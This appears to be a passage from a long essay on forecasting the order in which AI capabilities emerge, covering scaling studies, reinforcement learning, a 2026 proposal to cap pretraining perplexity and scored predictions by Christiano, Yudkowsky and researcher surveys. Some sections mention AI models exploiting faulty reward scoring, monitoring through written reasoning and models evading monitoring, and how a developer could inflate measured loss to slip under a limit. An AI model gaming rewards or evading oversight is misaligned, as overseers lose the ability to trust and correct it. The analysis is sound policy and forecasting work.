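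*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers one explanation for why scores stay flat and then suddenly rise. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions by how well the weaker models did on them. As models grew, they first got worse at the hardest questions and later improved. On the easiest questions they improved, got worse, then improved again. These opposite trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

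One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer the lowest probability of the four, and their preferred answers included the one that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses. However, sorting the questions by the models' own results may exaggerate this pattern. As models become more confident, they will tend to do worse on questions selected because models get them wrong, even if they have learned no new physics.

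Wu and Lo used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy. On three tests, this predicted the coming rise better than a single S-shaped curve did. But they decided which models to include in the fit by looking at the full results and judging by eye where accuracy starts to rise sharply. The method therefore shows that weaker models' results contain signs of the rise, but it has not yet predicted an onset that the forecaster did not already know.

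### Newer methods

Work since late 2025 has improved predictions of scores more than predictions of onsets. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) argues against the pessimistic reading of Lourie and colleagues. It reports a law that predicts accuracy on several popular tests directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a small neural network, partly because accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls with scale. The network is trained on the histories of open models and predicts how a new model's accuracy will continue from its record so far. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The method also worked on kinds of models and tasks absent from its training data. Because it needs the early part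 of the new model's record, it is more useful during a run than before one. Average error is also a poor measure of how well the method predicts onsets, since predicting "no change" is nearly always right for a task that stays at chance level for most of the run.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether such forecasts hold up over time. They used thousands of public models, with whatever training developers had added after pretraining, to estimate the score that only the best 2 percent exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On difficult mathematics problems, the limit kept rising over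 time.

With 10^24 operations, the estimated limits on attainable scores are 56.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 53.9 percent on the mathematics problems. The best models with that much compute would therefore pass 55 percent on MMLU-Pro but not on mathematics. Because the limits are so close, a rise of a few points in the mathematics limit could reverse the order in which models pass that mark, even with no change in compute.

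The strictest test of timing comes from very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when a two-layer model would learn to continue repeated sequences by tracking an internal component that forms shortly before the skill does. In blind tests with rules fixed in advance, the onset fell within the predicted interval in 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 5 of 5 runs. But when Howe designed a training language in which the component was useful for something else, it also formed in all ten runs where the model could not learn the skill. Predicting the order of several capabilities this way would require a similar precursor for each one, and researchers know very few.

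### Two onsets with overlapping error bars

Two good forecasts may still leave the order uncertain when their intervals overlap. The APPS forecast had a 90 percent interval of 250 to 500 billion parameters. Suppose the same method gives an interval of 300 to 600 billion for a second, imaginary programming test. If both forecasts are sound, a model with 70 billion parameters will almost certainly fail both tests, and one with a trillion will almost certainly do better than chance on both.

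To find the probability that APPS comes first, we can treat the errors as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Each interval covers a factor of two, which corresponds to a standard error of ln(2)/3.29, or 0.21. The second onset is 1.2 times as high as the first, a gap of ln(1.2), or 0.18. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.21 × √2, or 0.30. The gap is then 0.61 standard errors, so the chance that APPS comes first is about 73 percent.

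The order can be fairly certain even when the intervals overlap. If the second interval ran from about 410 to 820 billion, it would still overlap the first, but the chance that the predicted order is right would be 95 percent. Shared errors also make the order more certain, as they do with forecasts of dates. Both forecasts here use the same scaling law to convert loss into parameters, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance in the original example rises from 73 to 91 percent.

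A capability's onset varies between random seeds, and better curve-fitting cannot remove this variation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models of the same size trained with different seeds. On a simple repetition task, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but when a given model learned it varied at random. Two capabilities whose onsets are closer together than this variation could therefore appear in a different order in two training runs of the same model.

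## How later training, tools and developers' choices change the order

Two models of the same size can gain capabilities in different orders, and chance is only one reason. What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it, how its developers train it after pretraining, which tools it has and how long it may work on a problem. These factors help most with tasks that a model can split into steps or whose answers a program can check. Because they help some abilities more than others, they can change the order in which capabilities appear as well as the dates.

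### Writing out the steps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer a six-step puzzle immediately, it must do all six steps within that amount. If it writes the steps out first, it gets more computation with every token and can reread its earlier results. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.

*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, 2022) tested chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, on 23 tasks where earlier models had not beaten the average person. With it, PaLM beat the average person on 10 of the tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, did so on 17. On one of the 23, Web of Lies, reasoning in steps raised PaLM's scores from chance level to near-perfect.

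Scale still matters with chain-of-thought prompting. Errors on separate steps add up just as errors on separate tokens do, so the method only helps a model that gets most of the steps right. That is probably why success on Web of Lies still rose with model size. The method helps little on tasks with only one step, such as recalling the capital of a country. It therefore lets models solve logic puzzles and word problems earlier, relative to recall, than they otherwise would.

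### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. It works best where scoring is easy and reliable, as with mathematics problems that have a known answer or software that has to pass a set of tests. No existing program can score a business plan or a short story as reliably.

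Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed occasionally at the start. If the model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is less than 0.1 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore make rare successes reliable, but the first successes must come from pretraining or from practice on easier problems.

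Overall progress sped up around the time developers began to train reasoning models this way. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing alone doesn't prove that this training caused the speedup.

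A comparison of two OpenAI models from 2025 suggests how training choices can change the order. GPT-4.5 was mainly an advance in pretraining, while o3 had a higher loss but much more reinforcement learning. A review at the time, *On GPT-4.5*, credits GPT-4.5 with detailed knowledge, verbal intelligence and a kind of abstract writing skill, but advises readers to use another model for reasoning or code. This impression was tentative because the reviewer found the available tests of little help. If it is right, a developer who had only improved pretraining would have reached some writing thresholds before some programming ones, while one who relied on reinforcement learning would have reached them in the opposite order.

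### Tools and longer thinking

A tool can change which skill a task requires. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four-digit numbers, but a much smaller model can get such sums right if it recognises a sum and copies the digits into a calculator. Similarly, a model with a search engine can look up rare facts instead of memorising them from its training text. Adding with a calculator and adding without one are different capabilities under the definition used here, because the test conditions differ, and they can have very different onsets. Tools also let a model run its own program and correct the errors, which brings forward the ability to do long programming tasks more than the ability to do tasks that give no feedback on mistakes.

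Extra computation at run time can reverse the order of two capabilities even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives a good answer to task A in 10 percent of attempts and to task B in 2 percent, and a program can check the answers to B but not to A. With one attempt at each, a forecaster would rank A ahead. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer to B is 87 percent, and the program will pick it out. The model will also produce some good answers to A, but the user can't tell which they are. Without a checker, the user could take the most common answer, but this helps only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

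Longer thinking helps less when a model makes its mistake before it starts reasoning. A model that misreads a picture can reason carefully from the wrong information, so it may fail at a task people find easy even though it solves long problems they find hard.

### What developers choose to teach

In 2023, Amodei had found specific abilities very hard to predict. In a 2026 interview, he said that overall progress had gone at about the pace he expected, but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. This admission is striking because he runs one of the companies that chose that direction. It also fits the earlier evidence, in which forecasters do better with the average than with its parts.

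Developers had clear reasons to favour code. Programs can test it, plenty of it is available as training text, customers pay for it, and it speeds up the developers' own research. A forecaster in 2023 could have listed these reasons and predicted that programming would come early, but would also have had to guess that training on checkable tasks would work so well and that developers would spend so heavily on it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated tasks with a way to score the result, and someone has to decide what each one trains a model to do.

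Developers also adopt the same technique at different times. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people attribute this second acceleration to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year later. The data are too sparse to settle the matter. If the suggestion is right, the order at the frontier depends partly on which company adopts a method first and on that company's priorities, and scaling laws include neither factor.

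### The proposal to limit perplexity

The question of how much pretraining determines became practical in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning to become less reliable, and suggested a successor to it as one milestone.

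OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

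The case for using perplexity starts from Pachocki's view that the many methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. Reinforcement learning gives this some support, since a model with a lower loss will usually have more initial successes to build on. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) opposes relying on one measure but grants that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in method, so a developer who trained an equally good model with a tenth of the compute would escape a compute limit but not a loss limit.

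Perplexity has another advantage because the order in which abilities appear is hard to predict. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but can't name them. A rule that lists dangerous abilities misses any that nobody thought of, but a limit on general progress would delay those too.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out everything after pretraining. The Chinese column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models. These figures use Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

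| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, the index rose from 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss hardly changed.

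However, the index can't show which abilities moved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form, a model with ability C gets an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where s describes how steeply scores rise. A model reaches 50 percent when C equals D, so the formula has every model pass the benchmarks in the same order. If GPT-4.5 is better than o3 at writing and worse at code, the index averages the difference away. It also depends on which tests go into it. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the research group, describes most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version as internal, and warns that the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

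Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. If a developer trained a model to give one correct token in 50 a probability a thousand times too low, its measured loss would rise by 0.02 × ln(1,000), or 0.14 nats, which is nearly the whole difference in loss between GPT-4 and OpenAI's recent models. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors with access to the training data and code would catch the crude tricks, but that it may be unclear what counts as a trick when a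 company changes its training objective for other reasons.

Honest measurements can mislead too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models both have a total loss of 900 nats on the same file of code, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69 nats per token. The second would seem to have reached the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities, although it predicts the file no better than the first. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this problem if every company uses the same text, but at present each uses its own code.

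The third drawback is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be "a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to exploit faults in the scoring, and according to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that he raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay includes.

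### How much a limit would hold back

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, quantified Kaplan's first objection using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a line that predicts the reasoning model's score on Epoch's index from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rate at fixed loss was about 52 percent of the overall rate, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was much the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or other material.

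Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. It might not, because companies under a limit would put more into later training and their models might improve faster than the ones studied, or the gains from a fixed level of pretraining could run out. Developers of open models can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and a limit would hold those closed models back too.

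Some of Anthropic's data support Pachocki's view. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above the company's strongest released model on the index. At Anthropic, better pretraining coincided with large gains in ability, as it has at OpenAI since early 2026, although both companies presumably improved their later training at the same time.

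Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but consider it incomplete. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the limit. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods and could use them all at once if the limit were lifted. They still expect the limit to provide more time, and they would add limits on research into pretraining methods.

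I think Kaplan is right that loss alone can't rank models by what they can do, and Pachocki is right that it captures much of what makes them improve. A limit on loss would also change the order in which later abilities arrive. Abilities that depend mainly on knowledge absorbed in pretraining would slow down most, while programming, mathematics and other tasks whose answers can be checked would continue to improve. Automating AI research depends heavily on those tasks, so the limit might delay it least, even though it is the ability that most worries the limit's supporters.

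### Thresholds in law

Most existing rules use compute rather than loss. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds are attractive because a company can estimate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

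*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) objects that these efforts largely assume that bigger pretraining runs are the route to more advanced AI, while companies were already turning to reasoning at run time. Later events have strengthened the objection. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that started at 10^26 could therefore miss some of the most capable models, depending on how it counts the compute from later training.

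A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms grow more efficient, even without a change of method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold. A loss threshold would not have this weakness, but like a compute threshold, it would not account for later training.

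Uneven ability is also a problem for both kinds of rule. Suppose regulators find that models can first carry out a serious cyberattack at a loss of 0.80, and require safeguards from that point. If a company then trains a model heavily on security tasks, the ability might appear earlier, at a loss of 0.88, and the safeguards would come too late. Another company might reach 0.80 with a model that is poor at security, and have to guard against something its model can't do. A single number could represent a list of abilities only if every developer's models gained them in the same order and at the same loss.

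A more robust rule would use compute or loss to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which safeguards they need. Because prompts, tools and further training can add abilities, evaluators would have to test a model with the best of each that a determined user could obtain, and repeat the tests when better ones appear. They also shouldn't assume that a model that fails an easy task will fail a harder one, since a model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still be able to find a flaw in an operating system.

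## What forecasters said would come first, and what did

Few people have recorded predictions of the order in which AI capabilities would arrive. Most recorded forecasts give a date or a probability for one milestone at a time, so readers have to infer an order by comparing them. One exception is a question about order that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, which was resolved five years later.

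### The Riemann hypothesis or rapid growth

In their 2021 debates, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events on which they would bet differently. Yudkowsky thought that AI could achieve startling technical feats while the economy hardly changed. His example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Christiano answered tentatively in September 2021: "1/3 that RH has an automated proof before sustained 7%/year GWP growth?" RH is the Riemann hypothesis, and GWP is gross world product, the output of the world economy. At 7% a year, it doubles in about ten years. He gave a probability for the order of the two events but no date for either.

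Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky might put more than 90 percent on the same outcome. Yudkowsky replied that any such figure would mostly reflect his doubt that growth would reach 7 percent before the world ended. He eventually put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at "maybe 65% if timelines are relatively long" and 40 percent if only about five years remained, since people might not get around to this particular problem by then. He also worried that growth might reach 7 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, and wanted somebody else's estimate of that risk before betting at 80 percent or more. Christiano's 1/3 and Yudkowsky's 65 percent are therefore estimates of different things, and Yudkowsky never gave a final number for Christiano's question.

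On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, and had run the proof through several checking programs.

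World growth is well below 7 percent. In the Xinhua news report *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, Geng and Liu (2026) give the International Monetary Fund's October figures as 3.5 percent for 2025, 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. The proof came first, an outcome Christiano had given a one-in-three chance.

Forecasts of the date were much less accurate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a date of about 2035 just before the announcement, and a date in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day period that included the proof, it gave a probability of 0.05 percent.

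The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström did better on a question about order. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he recalls a seminar in September 2025 where someone asked whether a human or an AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis. He picked AI, because people had struggled with the problem for so long that any solution in the near term would probably involve AI. He could answer without knowing when a proof would come, and he evidently didn't expect one so soon. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), he calls the announcement a huge surprise, even after OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model the month before.

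### Whether it was an automated proof

Christiano wrote "automated proof" and Yudkowsky wrote "machine-proven", but neither said how much human help would be acceptable. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes joint work with Claude. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested how many times to repeat a central construction, which Alpöge singles out as the suggestion most astonishing to mathematicians.

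If "automated" means that a person states the problem and a machine does the rest, this proof does not qualify. Some evidence also suggests that the guidance mattered. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt produced a new result on a related problem. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself at that point. Three months later, an attempt in which a mathematician chose the direction succeeded. But a new idea or a better model may also explain part of the difference, since Alpöge's own timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

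On a looser reading, a proof is automated if a machine found and wrote out most of it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the written proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16, about six weeks after it begins, so the average was roughly 6,000 pages a day, more than any person could write or even read. This reading seems closer to what the two men had in mind, since they were discussing what AI would be capable of, and a machine that can do this is capable of mathematics at the highest level.

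A strict judge would say neither of Christiano's two events has happened yet. That judge could also never settle the question cleanly, because future models will be able to read Alpöge's proof before attempting their own.

### What each man had said it would show

Without insisting on a bet, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would at least agree that a proof before big AI-driven growth "sounds more Eliezerverse than Paulverse", meaning closer to the world Yudkowsky expected than to the one Christiano did. Christiano partly declined, saying the next day that a proof would be "not that surprising" to him. This was because he expected 7 percent growth to come relatively close to the end of AI's development, leaving plenty of time for a proof before then.

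By his own account, the outcome counts only mildly against him. If Yudkowsky had settled on 90 percent, the outcome would have favoured him by 2.7 to 1, but part of that would have been credit for predicting slow growth rather than the proof.

Christiano thought sudden jumps in performance would be better evidence. He said he would be surprised if a single clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and more surprised the later it happened. He also thought this might not settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky would point to a new application that nobody had been measuring, and Christiano would answer that it wasn't worth much.

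Other signs they named favour Christiano. He had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small. AI now does a great deal of programming, but investment is large. Geng and Liu report that the IMF credits an AI investment boom with offsetting the economic drag from conflict in the Middle East. Yudkowsky had said that spending more than $50 billion on one model would feel a little more like Christiano's world, and that $10 trillion would feel much more like it.

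Yudkowsky's view of the proof seems to have changed. In 2021 he suspected that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved by techniques "still separated from AGI by great algorithmic gaps", and he liked it as a bet partly because he might win with a year or two to spare. After the proof, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be tested, including improvements to AI itself. The two positions are compatible, because the proof came from a general language model rather than a program built only for theorems. Still, his earlier remark is a reason to treat the proof as weaker evidence about AI in general than his later one suggests.

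Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that the proof means other advances are near but draws a more hopeful conclusion from the order in which capabilities arrived. Snider says AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, and considers this lucky for safety. Nobody planned that order, since companies were training their models for both. Snider's description may be too broad, because mathematicians can check a proof by computer, and success there does not establish that AI is equally far ahead in research that needs experiments or judgement.

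### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the best secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed when an AI would win a gold medal. They answered almost the same question, so their probabilities can be compared.

Christiano extrapolated from the results of an early OpenAI theorem prover. His median guess was that in five years automated solvers would handle about 10 percent of the problems shortlisted for the contest, excluding two types that suit computers. He said a gold medal in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level". He soon raised that probability to 2 percent, and gave less than 4 percent for a gold medal by the end of 2025. He admitted that the trend was a poor guide so far ahead, because little money had gone into theorem proving and a developer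 could quickly spend far more.

Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025. He based this on his impression of the field rather than on a graph. Existing methods looked odd to him, as if the field were waiting for one missing idea, and he would not have been surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 followed by a gold medal in 2024. Christiano later looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. The usual summary of their positions, under 8 percent against over 16 percent, is therefore right, though it reflects Christiano's revised estimate.

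In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. The models wrote their answers in ordinary prose, but the challenge that prompted the discussion called for proofs that a computer could check. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had estimated a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, as identified by a rule he set out, in any contest up to 2025.

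Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal by 2025 unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics, but he was right about part of the order. While explaining why he thought a gold medal in the next few years so improbable, he said that it "could be well before massive economic impact", and it was.

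The same exchange contains another forecast about which would come first, which nobody has scored. Yudkowsky's impression was that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars had what he called "freedom of the road". Neither man defined that phrase or said whose revenue figures to use.

### Guesses about GPT-4

People also made many predictions in the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In one online discussion in 2022, participants tried to name the least impressive thing that GPT-4 wouldn't be able to do. Each answer implies an order, because any capability GPT-4 lacked would have to come after all the ones it had.

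Several answers held up well. One participant said that GPT-4 would get the middle digits wrong when multiplying five-digit numbers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) later found that it got only 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. Another participant was about 85 percent sure that GPT-4 could not recognise letters and figures drawn with typed characters. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang et al., 2024) found that it recognised only about a quarter of single characters drawn this way. The same participant added that they would not be surprised if GPT-4 were used to produce new scientific insights. This was an explicit forecast that a model could do something people find hard before it could do something they find trivial.

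Whether other forecasts were right depended on the test. Someone was 90 percent sure that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer when asked for today's date. Whether it did depended on whether the developer had put the date into the model's hidden instructions. Someone else suggested that GPT-4 would fail to explain how chess strategy would change if pawns could move up to six squares on their first move. Before GPT-4 existed, another participant tried the question on GPT-3 and got a useless answer, then got a good one after explaining in the prompt what kinds of answer were not acceptable. A third forecaster was 95 percent sure that GPT-4 would be unable to contribute to "the core cognitive tasks involved in AI programming". Programmers were soon using it to write and debug such code, but it is unclear which of their tasks are the core ones.

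A month before GPT-4's release, another forecaster tried a more quantitative method. The forecaster estimated the model's compute, used a scaling law to predict its loss, and converted the loss into an MMLU score with a line fitted to earlier models. The predicted score was 79.4 percent, and the actual score was 86.4 percent. The forecaster later called the prediction fairly accurate because it was about 8 percent below the actual score. A commenter objected that scores near the top of the scale should be compared by error rate. GPT-4 got 13.6 percent of the questions wrong, while the forecast implied 20.6 percent, or about 50 percent more errors.

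The commenter has the better argument. The forecast would have given the wrong answer to a question about whether GPT-4 would pass 85 percent on MMLU before some other milestone. The forecaster also put GPT-4's compute at about a quarter of a later outside estimate and expected the model to accept only text, but it accepted images too. According to the review, many of the predictions were inaccurate even though they covered a single generation of models, and it is doubtful that anyone can predict capabilities more than five years ahead. The review contains no forecast of which abilities would come first, because the method produces one overall score.

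The most sceptical prediction came from nostalgebraist's *gpt-4 prediction* (2022), which argues that specific forecasts of this kind are close to gambling. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator, so the order in which abilities appeared had little to do with how hard they seem to people. No GPT model could yet read Morse code, and nostalgebraist was tempted to predict that GPT-4 would also fail, but had no reason to think that the skill needed more scale than GPT-4's rather than less, so a correct prediction would have shown nothing.

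Instead, nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful", and expected businesses to use it for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts, for at least a year, because nobody knew how to use language models well. A postscript added that either this prediction or OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth would come true, but not both. OpenAI had told investors to expect about $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and it took in about $3.7 billion, so the prediction failed by nostalgebraist's own test. The argument about Morse code still holds, and the failure somewhat supports it, since nostalgebraist knew the models well and still misjudged what the next one would be good for.

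### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked many AI researchers when machines will reach a long list of milestones. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 people who had published at two leading conferences responded in 2016, though only a few dozen answered about any one milestone. The table covers six milestones that we can now judge reasonably well, and gives the year by which the median forecast put the chance of reaching each at 50 percent.

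| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2025, when robots still folded more slowly |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | About 2023, with GPT-4 |
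| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US undergraduate mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | 2026, with OpenAI's October manuscripts |

Some of these outcomes are debatable. Pluribus never entered the World Series, and the date for the essay depends on who grades it. The last milestone required the machine to come up with the theorems, whereas OpenAI's manuscripts mostly dealt with problems people had already posed.

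Six milestones form 15 pairs, and the forecasts put 11 of them in the right order. All four mistakes involve laundry, which was forecast to come second but came last. The other five milestones arrived in the forecast order, even though two of the dates were wrong by 25 years or more. This result slightly overstates the researchers' accuracy, because the table omits most of the milestones that haven't happened yet, which are harder to judge. For example, the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2049, slightly before it matched the best Putnam entrants. No AI had openly written one when the DeepSeek model passed the Putnam mark, but the two forecasts were so close that this is only weak evidence against the predicted order.

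Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast in 2022 gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey and includes new milestones. Respondents expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in about 17 years, prove theorems fit for top journals in 22, and solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in 27.

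Those figures correspond to 2040, 2045 and 2050. Both mathematical milestones were reached in 2026, but electricians still wire houses. Harrison Dupré notes that the Riemann hypothesis was not the first Millennium problem solved that year, since OpenAI announced in September that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had seen GPT-4 and had made most of their predicted dates earlier, but they still expected the wiring milestone to come before both mathematical ones.

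### Panels and tournaments

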